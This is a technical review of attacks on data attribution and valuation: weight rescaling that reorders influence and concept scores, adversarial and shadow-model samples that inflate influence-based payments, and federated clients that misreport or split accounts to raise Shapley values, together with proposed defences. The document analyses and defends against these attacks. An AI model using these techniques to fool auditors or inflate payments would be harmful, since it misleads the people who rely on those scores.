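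One theory of why neural networks work on new data credited flat minima, where the loss rises slowly as the weights move away. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) proved that this rescaling can make the largest curvature of a minimum as large as one likes without changing the network's function, so that kind of flatness can't be the explanation. The rescaling also works in convolutional layers and with some other types of unit. According to *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021), when the rescaled weights feed into a batch normalisation layer, which standardises its inputs, the next layer needs no compensating change.

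*Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) contains a closer parallel to the manipulation of rankings. Some methods for shrinking networks rank hidden units by how much their activations vary, and the paper proves that rescaling can put these units in any order, as long as their activations vary at all. Nobody appears to have published rescaling as an attack on influence or concept scores, but a reader can check its effect on them by hand with elementary calculations.

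The first example uses the gradient-dot score. A network has two hidden ReLU units with incoming weights $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and both outgoing weights are 1. The test example is $(1,1)$, and the training examples are $A=(1,0)$ and $B=(0,1.2)$. If the model's error is the same on all three, the errors contribute only a common factor, which is omitted here. $A$ activates only the first unit and scores $1+1=2$, with 1 from the incoming weights and 1 from the outgoing weight. $B$ activates only the second unit and scores $1.2+1.2=2.4$, so $B$ ranks first.

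Rescaling the first unit with $c=2$ changes its incoming weights to $(2,0)$ and its outgoing weight to 0.5. The gradients for the incoming weights halve, both for $A$ and for the test example, so their part of the score falls from 1 to 0.25. The gradients for the outgoing weight double, so its part rises from 1 to 4. $A$ now scores 4.25 and $B$ still scores 2.4, but the network gives the same output for every input.

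In general $A$ scores $1/c^2+c^2$. This is lowest at $c=1$, so rescaling the first unit can raise $A$'s score without limit but can't lower it below 2. To demote $A$, the manipulator has to raise $B$'s score through the other unit. In a larger network, a very large $c$ makes one unit's outgoing part much larger than the rest of the score, so the examples are ranked by their error times that unit's activation. A vendor's example can therefore reach first place if it has the largest such product with the right sign for some unit that the test example also activates. Other examples that activate the same unit will rise with it.

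The scores of 2 and 4.25 for $A$ are equally valid, because a gradient-dot score describes the effect of one more training step from the current weights, and rescaling the weights changes that effect. TracIn adds up these effects over saved checkpoints, so rescaling only the final network leaves the contributions from earlier checkpoints unchanged. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* reports that the large gradients created by rescaling can push a network away from its original function when training continues, so someone who fine-tunes a heavily rescaled network may notice something odd.

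*The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) argues that these superfluous degrees of freedom should ideally not affect tools for analysing networks. An auditor who has the weights, which are normally needed to compute gradients, can test for this by rescaling some units at random and recalculating the ranking. If the ranking changes, it depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. The auditor could also convert every network to a standard form before calculating the ranking, for example by giving each unit's incoming and outgoing weights equal norms. The developer could then no longer choose the scale, although the standard form is itself a convention.

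### Why the exact inverse Hessian gives protection and damping removes it

The influence function escapes this problem if the Hessian is exact. Write the rescaling as $\theta'=T\theta$, where $T$ is a diagonal matrix with $c$ for each incoming weight and bias of the unit, $1/c$ for each outgoing weight and 1 for everything else. Dinh and colleagues show how the derivatives of the loss change:

$$g'=T^{-1}g,\qquad H'=T^{-1}HT^{-1}$$

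Here $g$ is the gradient on any example. The inverse Hessian becomes $TH^{-1}T$, and in the influence score each $T$ meets a $T^{-1}$:

$$g_{\text{test}}^\top T^{-1}\,(TH^{-1}T)\,T^{-1}g=g_{\text{test}}^\top H^{-1}g$$

Fisher, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical and Computational Guarantees for Influence Diagnostics*, give the corresponding result for any invertible linear change of parameters, in models with a single minimum. The cancellation is expected at a minimum, because the effect of giving an example more weight should not depend on the units used for the parameters.

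The Hessian of a ReLU network at a minimum has no exact inverse. Varying $c$ moves the weights along a curve of constant loss, so each working hidden unit adds a direction with zero curvature, and a matrix with such a direction cannot be inverted. The formula that uses the exact inverse Hessian would be unaffected by rescaling, but it cannot be applied to these networks.

The usual repair is damping, which adds a small number $\lambda$ to every diagonal entry of the Hessian before inverting it. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) describes damping as the standard practical remedy, and *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models* (2024) applies it to every influence-type method in its experiments. But $\lambda$ does not change when the weights do, so the factors no longer cancel. The damped score of the rescaled network is

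$$g_{\text{test}}^\top (H+\lambda T^2)^{-1}g$$

in terms of the original gradients and Hessian. In effect, the incoming weights of a rescaled unit now have damping $\lambda c^2$ and its outgoing weights have damping $\lambda/c^2$. An auditor may insist on a particular $\lambda$, but the developer decides how much damping each weight really gets.

The same small network shows the effect. It is at a minimum of the squared-error loss when the training set consists of $A$, $B$, and a twin of each with the same input and the opposite error. With this training set, the scores are as follows, omitting their common factor.

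| Score | $A$, original | $B$, original | $A$, rescaled | $B$, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-dot | 2.00 | 2.40 | 4.25 | 2.40 |
| Influence, damping close to zero | 2.00 | 1.67 | 2.00 | 1.67 |
| Influence, damping of 2 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 1.03 | 0.70 |

Rescaling barely changes either score when there is almost no damping, but it reverses their order at a damping of 2. That is heavy damping for this network, where the curvatures that matter are between 1 and 1.5. At 0.01, the value Yadav and colleagues used in their influence calculations, $A$ would change only from 1.98 to 1.99. How much a manipulator gains therefore depends on how many directions have less curvature than the damping. A ReLU network always has some, because of the rescaling directions, but experiments are needed to find how many there are and how much they affect a real ranking.

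Approximating the inverse iteratively makes the scores depend on the scale of the weights in another way. The solver in *Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference* (2025) converges only if the step size is small enough for the largest curvature. Rescaling can raise that curvature without limit, so a solver with fixed settings may stop too early or, more visibly, fail altogether.

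### Concept scores

The earlier two-unit example, where the sensitivity to stripes fell from 1 to −0.5, follows a general rule. Write $g_j$ for the gradient of the class output with respect to hidden unit $j$, and $v_j$ for that unit's entry in the CAV. The sensitivity is the sum of the products $g_jv_j$. Rescaling a unit by $c_j$ divides its gradient by $c_j$, since the unit's activation is now in larger numbers and each step of 1 counts for less. Pahde and colleagues prove that an unpenalised logistic regression also divides its weight for the unit by $c_j$. For a classifier CAV of this kind, the sensitivity becomes

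$$S(x)=\sum_j \frac{g_j(x)\,v_j}{c_j^2}$$

and the developer can make each unit's contribution as large or as small as it likes, although it can't change the sign of any one contribution. In the example, the contributions were 2 and −1, so any $c$ above $\sqrt2$ for the first unit makes the total negative.

The developer has the most freedom in the last hidden layer. If the class output is a weighted sum of that layer's activations, the gradient is the same for every photograph, so the TCAV score is 1 when the units' contributions add up to a positive number and 0 when they add up to a negative one. As long as one unit contributes positively and another negatively, the developer can choose either result. In earlier layers the gradient varies between photographs, so the developer needs units whose contributions keep the same sign across most of the class.

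The difference-of-means CAV kept its score in that example, as it does in general. Multiplying a unit's activations by $c_j$ also multiplies its averages over the concept and non-concept photographs by $c_j$, so the unit's entry in the CAV becomes $c_jv_j$. The gradient becomes $g_j/c_j$, so their product is still $g_jv_j$.

This protects the TCAV score, but not every score based on magnitude. Rescaling makes the CAV longer, so an analyst who first normalizes it to length 1 has to shrink it more, and the sensitivity in the example falls from 0.45 to 0.24.

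Pahde and colleagues describe scaling as a source of error and do not discuss deliberate manipulation. In one test they multiplied one axis of a two-dimensional dataset by 1,000, and the classifier CAV turned away from the true concept direction. A penalty on large classifier weights gives some protection because a very strong penalty pulls ridge or logistic regression towards the difference of means. But the developer can weaken this protection by multiplying every unit in the layer by 1,000. The classifier then needs weights only a thousandth as large, and the penalty hardly affects them.

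To fix this, Pahde and colleagues suggest normalising the activations before fitting the classifier, a step they say analysts commonly skip. Dividing each unit's activations by their spread removes $c_j$ from the CAV. The analyst must then measure the gradient in the same normalised units. In the example, if both units originally have a spread of 1, the normalised CAV stays at $(2,1)$ after the rescaling. Its dot product with the raw gradient $(0.5,-1)$ gives a sensitivity of 0, while using the normalised gradient $(1,-1)$ restores the original value of 1.

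### Fine-tuning a model to change its concept scores

Rescaling keeps the network's function fixed, which limits what a developer can do. A developer who accepts small changes in the outputs could instead fine-tune the model towards the wanted TCAV score, though no such attack appears to have been published. The published attacks leave the model unchanged and alter the concept images, as in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021), or the non-concept data, as in *Concept activation vectors* (2025).

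The closest model-side attack is by Heo and colleagues, who added the heatmap itself to the fine-tuning objective. The resulting heatmap changes carried over to the whole validation set. A TCAV score also depends on gradients that a developer can compute and train against, so there is no obvious obstacle to manipulating it the same way, although the CAV will move as the activations change.

Much of the technique already exists, developed for a legitimate purpose. Pahde and colleagues fine-tuned networks by adding the squared sensitivity $S(x)^2$ to the training loss, so that the network stops relying on an unwanted clue. They had stamped a time on 1% of the melanoma pictures in a collection of skin photographs, which taught a network to associate timestamps with melanoma. Before the correction, a heatmap method assigned 62% of the network's relevance to the timestamp when one was present.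 Penalising the sensitivity along a difference-of-means CAV reduced this to 26%. Using a CAV from a support vector machine, the most common classifier for computing CAVs, reduced it only to 55%. Accuracy on clean pictures fell from 82% to 80% with the first CAV and to 81% with the second.

Fine-tuning with the classifier CAV penalised sensitivity along one direction but left most of the network's reliance on the timestamp in place. This is worrying for an audit, because an auditor who fits the same type of CAV might find little sensitivity in a network that still uses the timestamp. Pahde and colleagues did not test this, since they calculated the post-correction TCAV scores along the true concept direction.

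Their penalty would also work poorly as an attack on a TCAV score, because it shrinks $S(x)$ towards zero, but a tiny positive value counts as much towards the score as a large one. In a network that estimates age from X-rays of hands, correction with a difference-of-means CAV reduced the distance between the TCAV score for an artificial brightness clue and the neutral value of 0.5 only from 0.46 to 0.37. An attacker would do better to replace the squared term with one that pushes $S(x)$ past zero on a chosen share of the photographs.

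Pahde and colleagues also ran a check that does not depend on any CAV. They inserted the unwanted clue into every test picture and measured accuracy again, which shows whether the network still responds to the clue, regardless of its gradients.

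## Data suppliers who alter their samples to raise their payment

In the retraining attack, the vendor needed help from the influence calculator, which trained the manipulated model. Wang et al. consider a vendor who works alone and has no control over the training, the test examples or the calculation of scores. The vendor can only alter its own samples before submitting them, and the developer then trains honestly on the submitted data.

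### Paying for the k most influential examples

Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Computational Copyright*, propose a royalty scheme for music generators that would create this incentive. For each generated song, the platform estimates how much less likely the song would have been if a given training piece had been missing. It then splits the song's royalty among the $K$ pieces with the highest estimates. Wang et al. attack the same kind of payment, with a set $V$ of validation examples in place of the songs. If every place in a top $k$ pays the same amount, a vendor who owns the samples $S$ receives this share of the money:

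$$c(S)=\frac{1}{k\,|V|}\sum_{v\in V}\big|\,S\cap\text{top}_k(v)\,\big|$$

Suppose there are three validation examples and $k=2$, so there are six paid places. The vendor owns samples P and Q, and other people own R, S and T. A high score means the sample is helpful.

| Validation example | P | Q | R | S | T | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 | P, R |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 3 | R, S |
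| 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 | S, T |

The vendor holds one of the six paid places. It then alters P, raising P's scores to 6, 4.5 and 3. For simplicity, the other scores don't change. P overtakes S on the second validation example, which doubles the vendor's share to a third, with the extra money coming from S's owner. The increases on the first and third examples earn nothing, because P was already in the top two on the first and is still outside the top two on the third.

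The choice of $k$ strongly affects who gets paid. Deng and colleagues simulated royalties for 500 generated songs and 28,000 training pieces, and measured how much went to the best-paid 1% of pieces.

| Pieces paid per song | Equal split | Split weighted by rank |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.6% | 59.6% |
| 10 | 13.0% | 22.7% |
| 100 | 4.3% | 13.7% |
| 500 | 2.6% | 10.8% |

A larger $K$ lowers a manipulator's maximum gain. With an equal split, a piece that is paid for every song earns 28,000 times the average at $K=1$ and 56 times at $K=500$. But a larger $K$ also lowers the score a piece needs to receive any payment, so it isn't obvious which setting is safer.

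### The Shadow Attack

The vendor has to alter its samples before the developer trains the model that will determine its payment. Wang et al. therefore assume that the developer retrains periodically and keeps most of its data each time. The next model should resemble the current one, so an alteration that would earn more under the current model should also earn more under the next.

A vendor can use the Shadow Attack if it knows what kind of data the developer uses but can't look inside the model. The vendor gathers similar data and trains imitation models, called shadow models. Because it has their weights, it can calculate how each small change to a sample would affect the scores. The shadow model technique comes from membership inference attacks, which try to find out whether a particular record was in a training set.

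It can't optimise the payment share directly, however. The share is a count, so it stays constant under most small changes and then jumps when a sample enters a top $k$. In the example above, the third score of P could rise from 1 to 3 without any effect on the payment. The attack replaces the count with a smooth stand-in, and it replaces costly influence scores with gradient-dot scores, which need no Hessian. If the stand-in is simply the sum of the scores, the vendor looks for the alteration $\delta$ that maximises

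$$\sum_{m}\sum_{v}\nabla_\theta L(v,\theta_m)\cdot\nabla_\theta L\big((x+\delta,\,y),\theta_m\big)$$

where $\theta_m$ are the weights of the shadow model $m$, and $v$ runs over the vendor's own validation examples. The label $y$ stays the same. Averaging over several shadow models makes it less likely that $\delta$ exploits a quirk of just one of them.

A sum is an imperfect guide to the payment because it includes increases that earn nothing, like two of the three in the example. The calculation also uses substitute data and models. Even so, Wang et al. report that the attack can inflate the vendor's payment by at least 200%.

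The approximations that developers use for large models may not protect them much against this. One of the best known is TRAK, which Deng and colleagues also tested for royalties. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) proves that TRAK's exact ranking can differ a lot from the true one, but that TRAK still separates samples with large influence from those with small influence. A supplier who makes a sample's influence large enough should therefore get it into the top $k$ under TRAK as well.

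### The Outlier Attack

The Outlier Attack requires much less knowledge. The vendor only has to send inputs to the current model and read its predictions, without knowing the data distribution or training its own models.

The attack relies on adversarial examples, inputs with small alterations that make a model give the wrong answer. A simple way to find one is to change a few pixels in an ordinary photograph of a cat, run the model on it, and keep the change only if the model becomes less confident that the picture shows a cat. After enough repetitions, the model misclassifies the picture, although a person still sees a cat. The vendor then submits the picture with the correct label.

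The influence formula for logistic regression shows why the altered picture earns more. One of its factors, $\sigma(-y\,\theta^\top x)$, is the probability the model gives to the wrong label for the vendor's sample. Suppose the model gives the correct label a 95% probability before the alteration and 10% after. The factor rises from 0.05 to 0.90, which by itself multiplies the sample's score by 18 on every validation example. Tiny changes can have this effect because $\theta^\top x$ sums thousands of them, all chosen to move it in the same direction. If the score omits the Hessian, the alteration otherwise affects only the dot product of the sample's features with those of the validation example, which usually changes much less.

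Multiplying every score by 18 also makes the negative scores more negative, but top-$k$ payment doesn't penalize negative scores. A supplier may be paid for a sample that scores $+10$ on one validation example and lose nothing for its $-10$ on another. If payment depended on the total score, the two would cancel. The attack therefore exploits, in part, a weakness in the payment rule rather than in the influence score.

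In Wang et al.'s tests on images and text, the Outlier Attack inflated the payment by 185% to 643%, depending on the setting. Keeping the training data secret is a poor defence because the attack doesn't use that data.

Text is harder than images to alter invisibly, because a word can't be changed by a tiny amount as a pixel can. The same is true of written music, which a model processes as a sequence of separate notes. *Investigating Domain-Specific Attacks on Data Attribution* (2026), a student project, reports that simple strategies based on chords, motifs and arpeggios can change the attribution scores of musical training samples. If that holds up, a composer could use music theory to manipulate the scores without optimisation software.

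### Why the effect survives retraining

Both attacks may lose their advantage because the developer trains the next model on the altered samples before calculating the scores. After that training, the altered cat may no longer be unusual for the model.

In many models, however, adding one sample to the training data reduces the error on that sample very little. This is easiest to see in ordinary linear regression, where there is an exact formula. Let $e_{\text{old}}$ be the error on the vendor's sample of a model trained on everyone else's data. Once the sample joins the training set, the error becomes

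$$e_{\text{new}}=(1-h)\,e_{\text{old}}$$

Here $h$ is the sample's leverage, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the model changes to fit that one sample. The average leverage is the number of parameters divided by the number of training examples. With 100 parameters and 10,000 examples, the average is 0.01, so a typical sample keeps 99% of its error because the model must also fit many other examples. The other data also matter, since $e_{\text{old}}$ is the sample's error under a model trained on the next round's data. If those data differ little from the current data, the vendor's measurements on the current model are a good forecast of $e_{\text{old}}$.

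The formula also shows when the attacker loses this protection. If a model has enough parameters to fit every training example exactly, $h$ is 1 and no error remains, so the sample's score at the final weights is zero. Large neural networks can come close to this. TracIn would still record the period when the network got the sample wrong, because it also counts earlier checkpoints.

### Attacks on memorisation scores

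*Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores* (Do, Chandrasekaran and Alabi, 2025) considers an attack by a lone vendor in a market that values each sample by how much the model has to memorise it. The memorisation score, a form of self-influence, is the probability that a model trained with the sample labels it correctly, minus the same probability for a model trained without it. If those probabilities are 95% and 20%, the score is 0.75. The vendor can alter images but not labels, and doesn't know exactly which memorisation-based method the market uses.

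The most effective attack tested treats an image's grid of pixels as a matrix, calculates its pseudoinverse (a generalised form of the inverse), and rescales the result into a valid image. With the VGG-11 network, this raised the memorisation score on all three image collections in the main experiments, including MNIST (handwritten digits) and SVHN (photographed digits).

| Collection | Score of unaltered images | Increase, 10 altered images | Increase, 100 | Increase, 1,000 |
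|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.01 | 0.62 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| SVHN | 0.08 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.13 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.09 |

The increase shrinks as the vendor alters more images. Presumably the altered images resemble one another, so a model trained without one of them can still learn the same thing from the others. Selling a very large number of altered images would therefore be self-defeating, but a vendor with a few dozen to sell wouldn't notice the problem. Test accuracy did not fall significantly.

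Do and colleagues also tried DeepFool, which pushes an image across the model's decision boundary with the smallest change it can find. It had almost no effect, although it seems very similar to the Outlier Attack. With ten altered images on a ResNet-18 network, it changed three substitutes for the memorisation score, which take less compute, by at most 0.03 in either direction.

Both findings can be right. DeepFool stops as soon as the image has crossed the boundary. The next model's boundary will lie in a slightly different place, so that model may label many of these images correctly without having seen them, in which case it has no need to memorise them. A vendor who pushes the image well past the boundary should do better. The scores also differ, since memorisation concerns the model's behaviour on the sample itself, while the top-$k$ payment depends on the sample's effect on validation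 examples. Measuring how much each difference matters would require running both attacks against both kinds of score.

### Is it a mistake to score outliers as influential?

Statisticians knew long before neural networks that a few unusual points can dominate an influence calculation. One cause is a large gradient, as with the altered cat. Examples that the model predicts confidently have small gradients and so tend to receive low scores, which *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) calls a "low-loss penalty". The inverse Hessian is a second cause. It enlarges gradients in directions where the loss is nearly flat, and *Hessian-based toolbox for reliable and interpretable machine learning in physics* (2021) explains that the gradients of unrepresentative points may lie in those directions. *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution* (2025) likewise finds that perturbations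 in directions where the data vary little have outsized effects on the scores.

*RelatIF* (Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite, 2020) identified the five most helpful training images for each of 10,000 test images, using a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. Only 4,869 different images filled these 50,000 places, and the network gave their correct labels an average probability of 51%. Under top-$k$ payment, the suppliers of these difficult images would receive all the money.

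Barshan and colleagues also removed top-ranked examples from the training set of a logistic regression on handwritten digits and retrained the model. Removing the examples that the influence function ranked first changed the model's parameters, and its losses across the training set, about ten times as much as removing the top examples from their own alternative ranking. So the influence function had correctly identified points that move the model. An outlier carries information that the other examples don't, so removing it would be expected to change the model.

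Even when a sample's influence is real, the influence score is a bad way to set its price. Paying by influence rewards vendors for data that the current model gets wrong, on the assumption that such data are scarce and expensive to find. Adversarial examples violate that assumption, because a vendor can turn any ordinary photograph of a cat into one using only queries to the model, without collecting any new information about cats.

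Barshan and colleagues designed their alternative to explain individual predictions, but it also bears on payment. It divides each influence score by the size of the parameter change that the training example causes:

$$\frac{I(z,z_{\text{test}})}{\|H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta)\|}$$

An example then scores highly if it pushes the model in the direction that matters for this test image, regardless of how strongly. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the number of different images in the top-five lists rose from 4,869 to 26,430, and the average probability of their correct labels rose to 93%. *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (2022) uses a simpler version, which scales every gradient to length 1.

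In the logistic formula, scaling the gradients cancels the factor that the Outlier Attack raised 18-fold, so the altered cat would score about the same as the original. Developers of language models have other reasons to scale gradients. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) found that without scaling, a search for influential texts often returns long, irrelevant ones, because their gradients tend to be large. LESS, a method that selects training data for language models, compares only the directions of gradients for a similar reason, according to *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026).

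A normalised score would probably weaken the Outlier Attack, but it wouldn't stop the Shadow Attack, which could optimise the normalised score instead. The normalised score also no longer estimates what would happen if the sample were missing, which is what made influence attractive as a basis for payment. A vendor whose unusual data really did change the model would lose money to vendors of typical data.

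### Screening out unusual samples

A buyer could instead reject suspicious samples before training. A person could spot pseudoinverse images at a glance, because they look nothing like ordinary photographs. Do and colleagues reply that manual inspection doesn't scale, and that some samples that look meaningless to people still help a model. Both points are fair, but checking a random hundred samples from each vendor would expose one who had altered a large part of its stock in this way. Adversarial examples would pass the same inspection because they look normal.

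An automatic filter could reject the samples on which the current model has the highest loss. This would catch adversarial and wrongly labelled samples, but also legitimate samples of anything rare. If a batch of 10,000 samples contained 100 adversarial ones and 300 legitimate but rare ones, a filter that rejected all 400 would stop the attack, but three quarters of the samples it rejected would be legitimate.

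Those 300 may be some of the most useful samples in the batch. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020) found that networks memorise outliers and mislabelled examples, but also examples that significantly improve accuracy on similar-looking test images. The effect on accuracy is greater for groups with few examples in the data, so filtering by loss would harm the model's performance most on those groups.

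Deng and colleagues warn that makers of niche music may leave the market if it underpays them, which would make the training data more uniform and the models worse. *Benchmarking Robust Aggregation in Decentralized Gradient Marketplaces* (2025) raises a similar concern about markets where sellers supply gradients instead of raw data. If a filter discards half of the gradients that buyers have paid for, the model stays sound but the market fails.

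A buyer also cannot reliably detect manipulation by checking whether a highly paid sample resembles the output it is paid for. Deng and colleagues compared three measures of musical similarity with the effect of retraining without parts of the data. The correlations were between 0.01 and 0.07, compared with 0.41 for the better of their two influence methods. They also found pieces that scored high on influence but sounded unlike the generated music, and removing those pieces made the model markedly less likely to produce that music. A rule that paid only for audible resemblance would therefore deny payment to honest composers whose work influenced the output, as well as to manipulators.

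Looking for signs of the alteration itself may be more promising. If a model doesn't recognise a rare bird in a photograph, it probably still won't after the photograph is slightly blurred. But blurring a photograph of a cat that was altered to fool the model may remove the pixel changes, so that the model recognises the cat again. A buyer could therefore reject only the samples whose loss drops sharply after blurring, which would keep most rare samples. A vendor who knew about the test could search for alterations that withstand blurring, but these would have to be larger and so easier to see.

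## Participants who synthesise, split or copy data, and payment rules that resist them

Blurring and similar filters are meant to detect altered samples. A participant can also inflate its payment with samples that show no trace of alteration, by generating new ones, dividing its data among several accounts, or submitting the same data more than once. Most of the payment rules discussed here are versions of the Shapley value, which pays each participant according to how much it improves the model on average, across all the orders in which participants could join. Several of these rules' weaknesses come from the choice of who or what counts as a participant.

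### A client that generates data for the classes it lacks

Federated training lets several organisations, such as hospitals, train one model without handing over their data. In each round, a server sends the current model to the participants, or clients. Each client trains it on its own data and returns only the change in the weights, called its update. The server averages the updates, counting those from clients with more data more heavily, and applies the average to the model before the next round.

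To divide money among the clients, the server can compute a Federated Shapley Value for each one. In each round, it averages how much the client's update improves the model's accuracy when added to various combinations of the other clients' updates. It then sums these averages over all rounds. Leave-one-out, a score that takes less computation, compares performance with and without the client.

Gao, Hui and colleagues attack both scores in *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed*. Their attacker is a single client that sees only its own data and the models that the server sends out. It also has an image generator that someone has already trained on similar pictures. Like the other clients, it holds pictures from only some of the classes, so in each round it generates a small batch labelled with classes it lacks. It tunes the generator's input to minimise the sum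 of three terms:

- the angle between the batch's training gradient and a reference direction that stands for the shared model's recent progress, so that the update looks helpful
- the difference in length between that gradient and the reference, so that the update isn't conspicuously large or small
- the ordinary classification loss on the batch, so that the pictures remain useful for training

The client then trains on its real and synthetic pictures together and sends the result to the server.

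A real client may not be able to do all of this. The threat model takes the reference direction from the last change in the shared model, which every client can see. But the algorithm as described uses the median of the honest clients' updates, which only the server sees. If the experiments used the median, they may overstate the danger.

The main experiments had ten clients with about 3,000 pictures each, and the attacker was the client with the lowest score. The table shows the attacker's share of the total Federated Shapley Value and the accuracy of the shared model, without and with the attack.

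| Pictures | Network | Attacker's share | Attacker's rank | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 5.5% → 16.8% | 10 → 2 | 76.8% → 77.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | WRN-28-10 | 0.0% → 7.6% | 10 → 6 | 70.1% → 77.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG16 | 0.0% → 11.6% | 10 → 4 | 71.6% → 69.7% |
| FashionMNIST | ResNet-18 | 0.0% → 7.4% | 10 → 6 | 73.1% → 72.2% |
| FashionMNIST | WRN-28-10 | 0.0% → 8.9% | 10 → 7 | 64.5% → 60.1% |
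| FashionMNIST | VGG16 | 0.0% → 10.7% | 10 → 5 | 73.2% → 69.6% |
| SVHN | ResNet-18 | 0.0% → 9.3% | 10 → 6 | 84.1% → 81.2% |
| SVHN | WRN-28-10 | 0.0% → 9.5% | 10 → 7 | 75.7% → 77.7% |
| SVHN | VGG16 | 0.0% → 12.6% | 10 → 6 | 83.5% → 81.1% |

Gao and colleagues subtract the lowest client's score from every client's before computing the shares, so a share of zero means only that the client scored lowest. The 5.5% in the first row doesn't fit this rule. The attack typically raised the worst client's share to about a tenth of the total, which is an equal share. Clients that already ranked high gained little or nothing. The attacker's share also rose with leave-one-out scores, though the paper shows these for only one combination of dataset and network.

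Gao and colleagues say that accuracy stays within a narrow margin, but their figures range from a loss of 4.4 points to a gain of 7.1, so the models are only loosely matched in accuracy. The gain of 7.1 points also makes it unclear whether the client is cheating at all. Its generator learned from pictures that the other clients may not have, so the synthetic batch can add new information to the training, and a score that measures improvement should then go up.

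Part of the effect needs no synthetic data. When the attacker sent an update in the reference direction with a plausible length, the lowest-ranked client rose to seventh place, compared with fourth for the full attack. The Shadow and Outlier Attacks of Wang et al., adapted to this setting, raised it to sixth and eighth, respectively. Altered samples seem to have much less effect when the server scores a client's whole update instead of individual samples.

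Gao and colleagues tried only one defence, trimming, in which the server discards updates that lie far from the rest. In three settings, trimming caught the attacker in at most 2% of rounds, while picking one of the ten clients at random would catch it in 10%. The attacker deliberately keeps its updates near the middle of the group, so the server discards honest clients with unusual data instead. Nobody appears to have tried a more direct check on this attack, such as testing each update on every class separately and questioning any client whose update improves performance on a class the client claims to have no data for.

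Other robust ways of combining updates protect the model but can distort clients' contribution scores. In *On the Fragility of Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning*, Pejo, Biczok and colleagues (2025) found that the choice of method substantially changes these scores, even though the methods are meant only to improve training. One such method, Krum, keeps a single update per round, the one closest to its neighbours. Removing any other client usually leaves the model unchanged, so an honest client can get a leave-one-out score of zero for that round. Pejo and colleagues also designed two attacks, one that raises the attacker's score and one that lowers a chosen rival's. The second is just as profitable as the first when clients compete for a fixed sum.

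### Misreporting while the server measures value

Some valuation methods have clients train extra models on subsets of their data. Since the server never sees the data, it can't check whether a client uses the right subset. *Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) shows how a client can exploit this.

Suppose the full model is 80% accurate, and retraining it without one of a client's two blocks of data gives 79% if the client behaves honestly. The leave-one-out value of the missing block is then 1 percentage point. But the client still contributes its other block to the retraining, and can scramble that block's labels. If accuracy falls to 50% as a result, the missing block appears to be worth 30 points. The full model is unaffected because the client behaved honestly when it was trained.

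The same attack works on every linear valuation rule, which computes a client's value as a weighted sum of the performances of models trained on different subsets. The client improves the models that have a positive weight in its own value and degrades those that have a negative weight, taking some care not to raise its rivals' values too. In experiments, this increased an attacker's Shapley value by up to 210% and its leave-one-out value by four orders of magnitude. The leave-one-out increase is probably so large because honest leave-one-out values are often close to zero.

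Zheng and colleagues identify the linear rules that resist the attack and propose one of them, Truth-Shapley, under which a client does best by reporting honestly. The rule addresses lies told during the valuation runs, so it does not cover a client that consistently trains on synthetic data.

### Splitting one owner into several

An owner can also gain without changing or misreporting any data. Suppose a model's performance equals the square root of the number of data points it trains on, and owners A and B have two points each. Training on all four points gives a performance of 2. Whoever joins first adds $\sqrt2$, about 1.41, and the other adds the remaining 0.59, so each has a Shapley value of 1.00.

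Now A registers its two points under two names, and the market treats each name as a participant. B is equally likely to join first, second or third.

| A's points already present when B joins | B's contribution | Probability, A under one name | Probability, A under two names |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.41 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

B's average falls from 1.00 to 0.91, and A's two names together receive the other 1.09.

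Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful Group Shapley Value*, call this a shell company attack. They prove that splitting pays on average if $g(s)$, the expected gain in performance from adding one point to $s$ others, satisfies

$$g(s)-g(s+1)>g(s+1)-g(s+2)$$

This means that the benefit of another point falls quickly at first and then more and more slowly, as it does on a typical learning curve. That is why B's middle contribution in the table, 0.73, is much closer to 0.59 than to 1.41. The proof assumes that everyone's points come from the same distribution.

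Splitting can earn an owner even more when data are useful only in combination. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) considers two owners whose data are worth 1 together and nothing apart, so each receives 1/2. If one of them splits its data into two indispensable parts, each of the three participants receives 1/3, and the splitter collects 2/3. With ten such owners, one that splits into three would multiply its payment by 2.5.

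The two-owner example is enough to prove that no payment rule can both give every account exactly its Shapley value and ensure that no owner ever gains by opening more accounts. A rule that resists splitting must therefore assign values to something other than accounts.

### Adding up the values of individual points

The Faithful Group Shapley Value computes a Shapley value for every data point and pays each owner the sum for its points. In the square-root example, each of the four points is worth 0.50, so A receives 1.00 however many names it uses. Lee and colleagues prove that this is the only rule for valuing groups of points that satisfies five conditions:

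- **Null player:** a group gets nothing if no part of it ever changes performance.
- **Symmetry:** two groups of the same size get equal values if their points can stand in for one another.
- **Linearity:** if the performance measure is a weighted sum of two others, each group's value is the same weighted sum of its values under those two.
- **Efficiency:** the values of all groups add up to the performance of the model trained on all the data.
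- **Faithfulness:** a group's value doesn't depend on how the rest of the data are divided into groups.

Faithfulness and efficiency together rule out the attack. When A splits, neither B's value nor the total can change, so A's names must together receive what A received before.

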